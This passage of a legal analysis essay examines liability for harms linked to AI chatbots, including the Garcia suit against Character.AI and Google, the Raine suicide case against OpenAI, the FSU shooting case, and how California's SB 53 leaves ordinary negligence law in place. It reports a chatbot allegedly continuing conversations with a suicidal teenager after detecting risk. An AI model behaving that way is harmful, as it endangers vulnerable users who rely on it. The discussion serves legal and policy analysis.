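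If the hospital is bankrupt, the rules for collecting the money matter as much as the shares of fault. In some American states, each party pays only its own share, so a developer with 20% of the fault would pay $200,000 and the patient would bear the rest. Elsewhere, the patient could recover some or all of the hospital's share from the developer. Under the EU directive, two companies liable for the same damage each owe the victim the full amount, and they settle the division between themselves. That protects victims, but if the deployer can't pay, a rich developer may have to cover the damage caused by the deployer's product.

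A developer whose model runs inside another company's app may also be held liable for harm the app causes. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied computing infrastructure suited to the company's needs. The judge let the claim proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the defective product. Publishing research that another company later used would not have been enough to support the claim.

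Companies also blame the user. Adam Raine, a California student, killed himself at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs call ChatGPT a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI, whose usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, blamed Raine's misuse of the product, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The family's lawyer answered that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

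The usage policy is a weak defence. A ban in the terms of use is unlikely to stop a suicidal teenager, and misuse is the weakest excuse when the company could foresee it. OpenAI's other argument, which bears on whether the chatbot caused Raine's death, is stronger. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals may also hurt OpenAI, because each time the chatbot detected the danger, it could have done something other than continue the conversation.

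When a user attacks someone else, the user bears most of the blame, and the dispute is over whether the developer shares any of it. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is reasonable if his messages looked like any other user's, but weak if they described the attack and OpenAI had a workable way to notice.

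### What SB 53 leaves to ordinary liability law

A person harmed by an AI model can't sue for a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules, since only California's Attorney General can seek the penalties. But the law, as recorded in AGORA, does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law, so a company that publishes every required document can still be liable for negligence or a defective product.

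SB 53 also does not define how careful a developer must be. The legislature said in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it did not make this an enforceable duty, which SB 1047 would have done. Courts will have to work out what due care means when someone sues.

The disclosures may help victims. If a company promised monthly tests in its framework and skipped them, a victim could use the promise to argue that the company thought monthly tests were reasonable. The victim might also ask the court to presume that the company was careless. California courts can presume this when someone breaks a statute intended to prevent that kind of harm, and a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks SB 53. A developer would answer that the legislature wanted transparency, not a new basis for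 compensation, and no court has settled the point.

A developer that kept every promise in its framework would be in a better legal position, but it could still be held liable. It wrote the framework itself, and a jury could decide that a reasonable company would have promised more.
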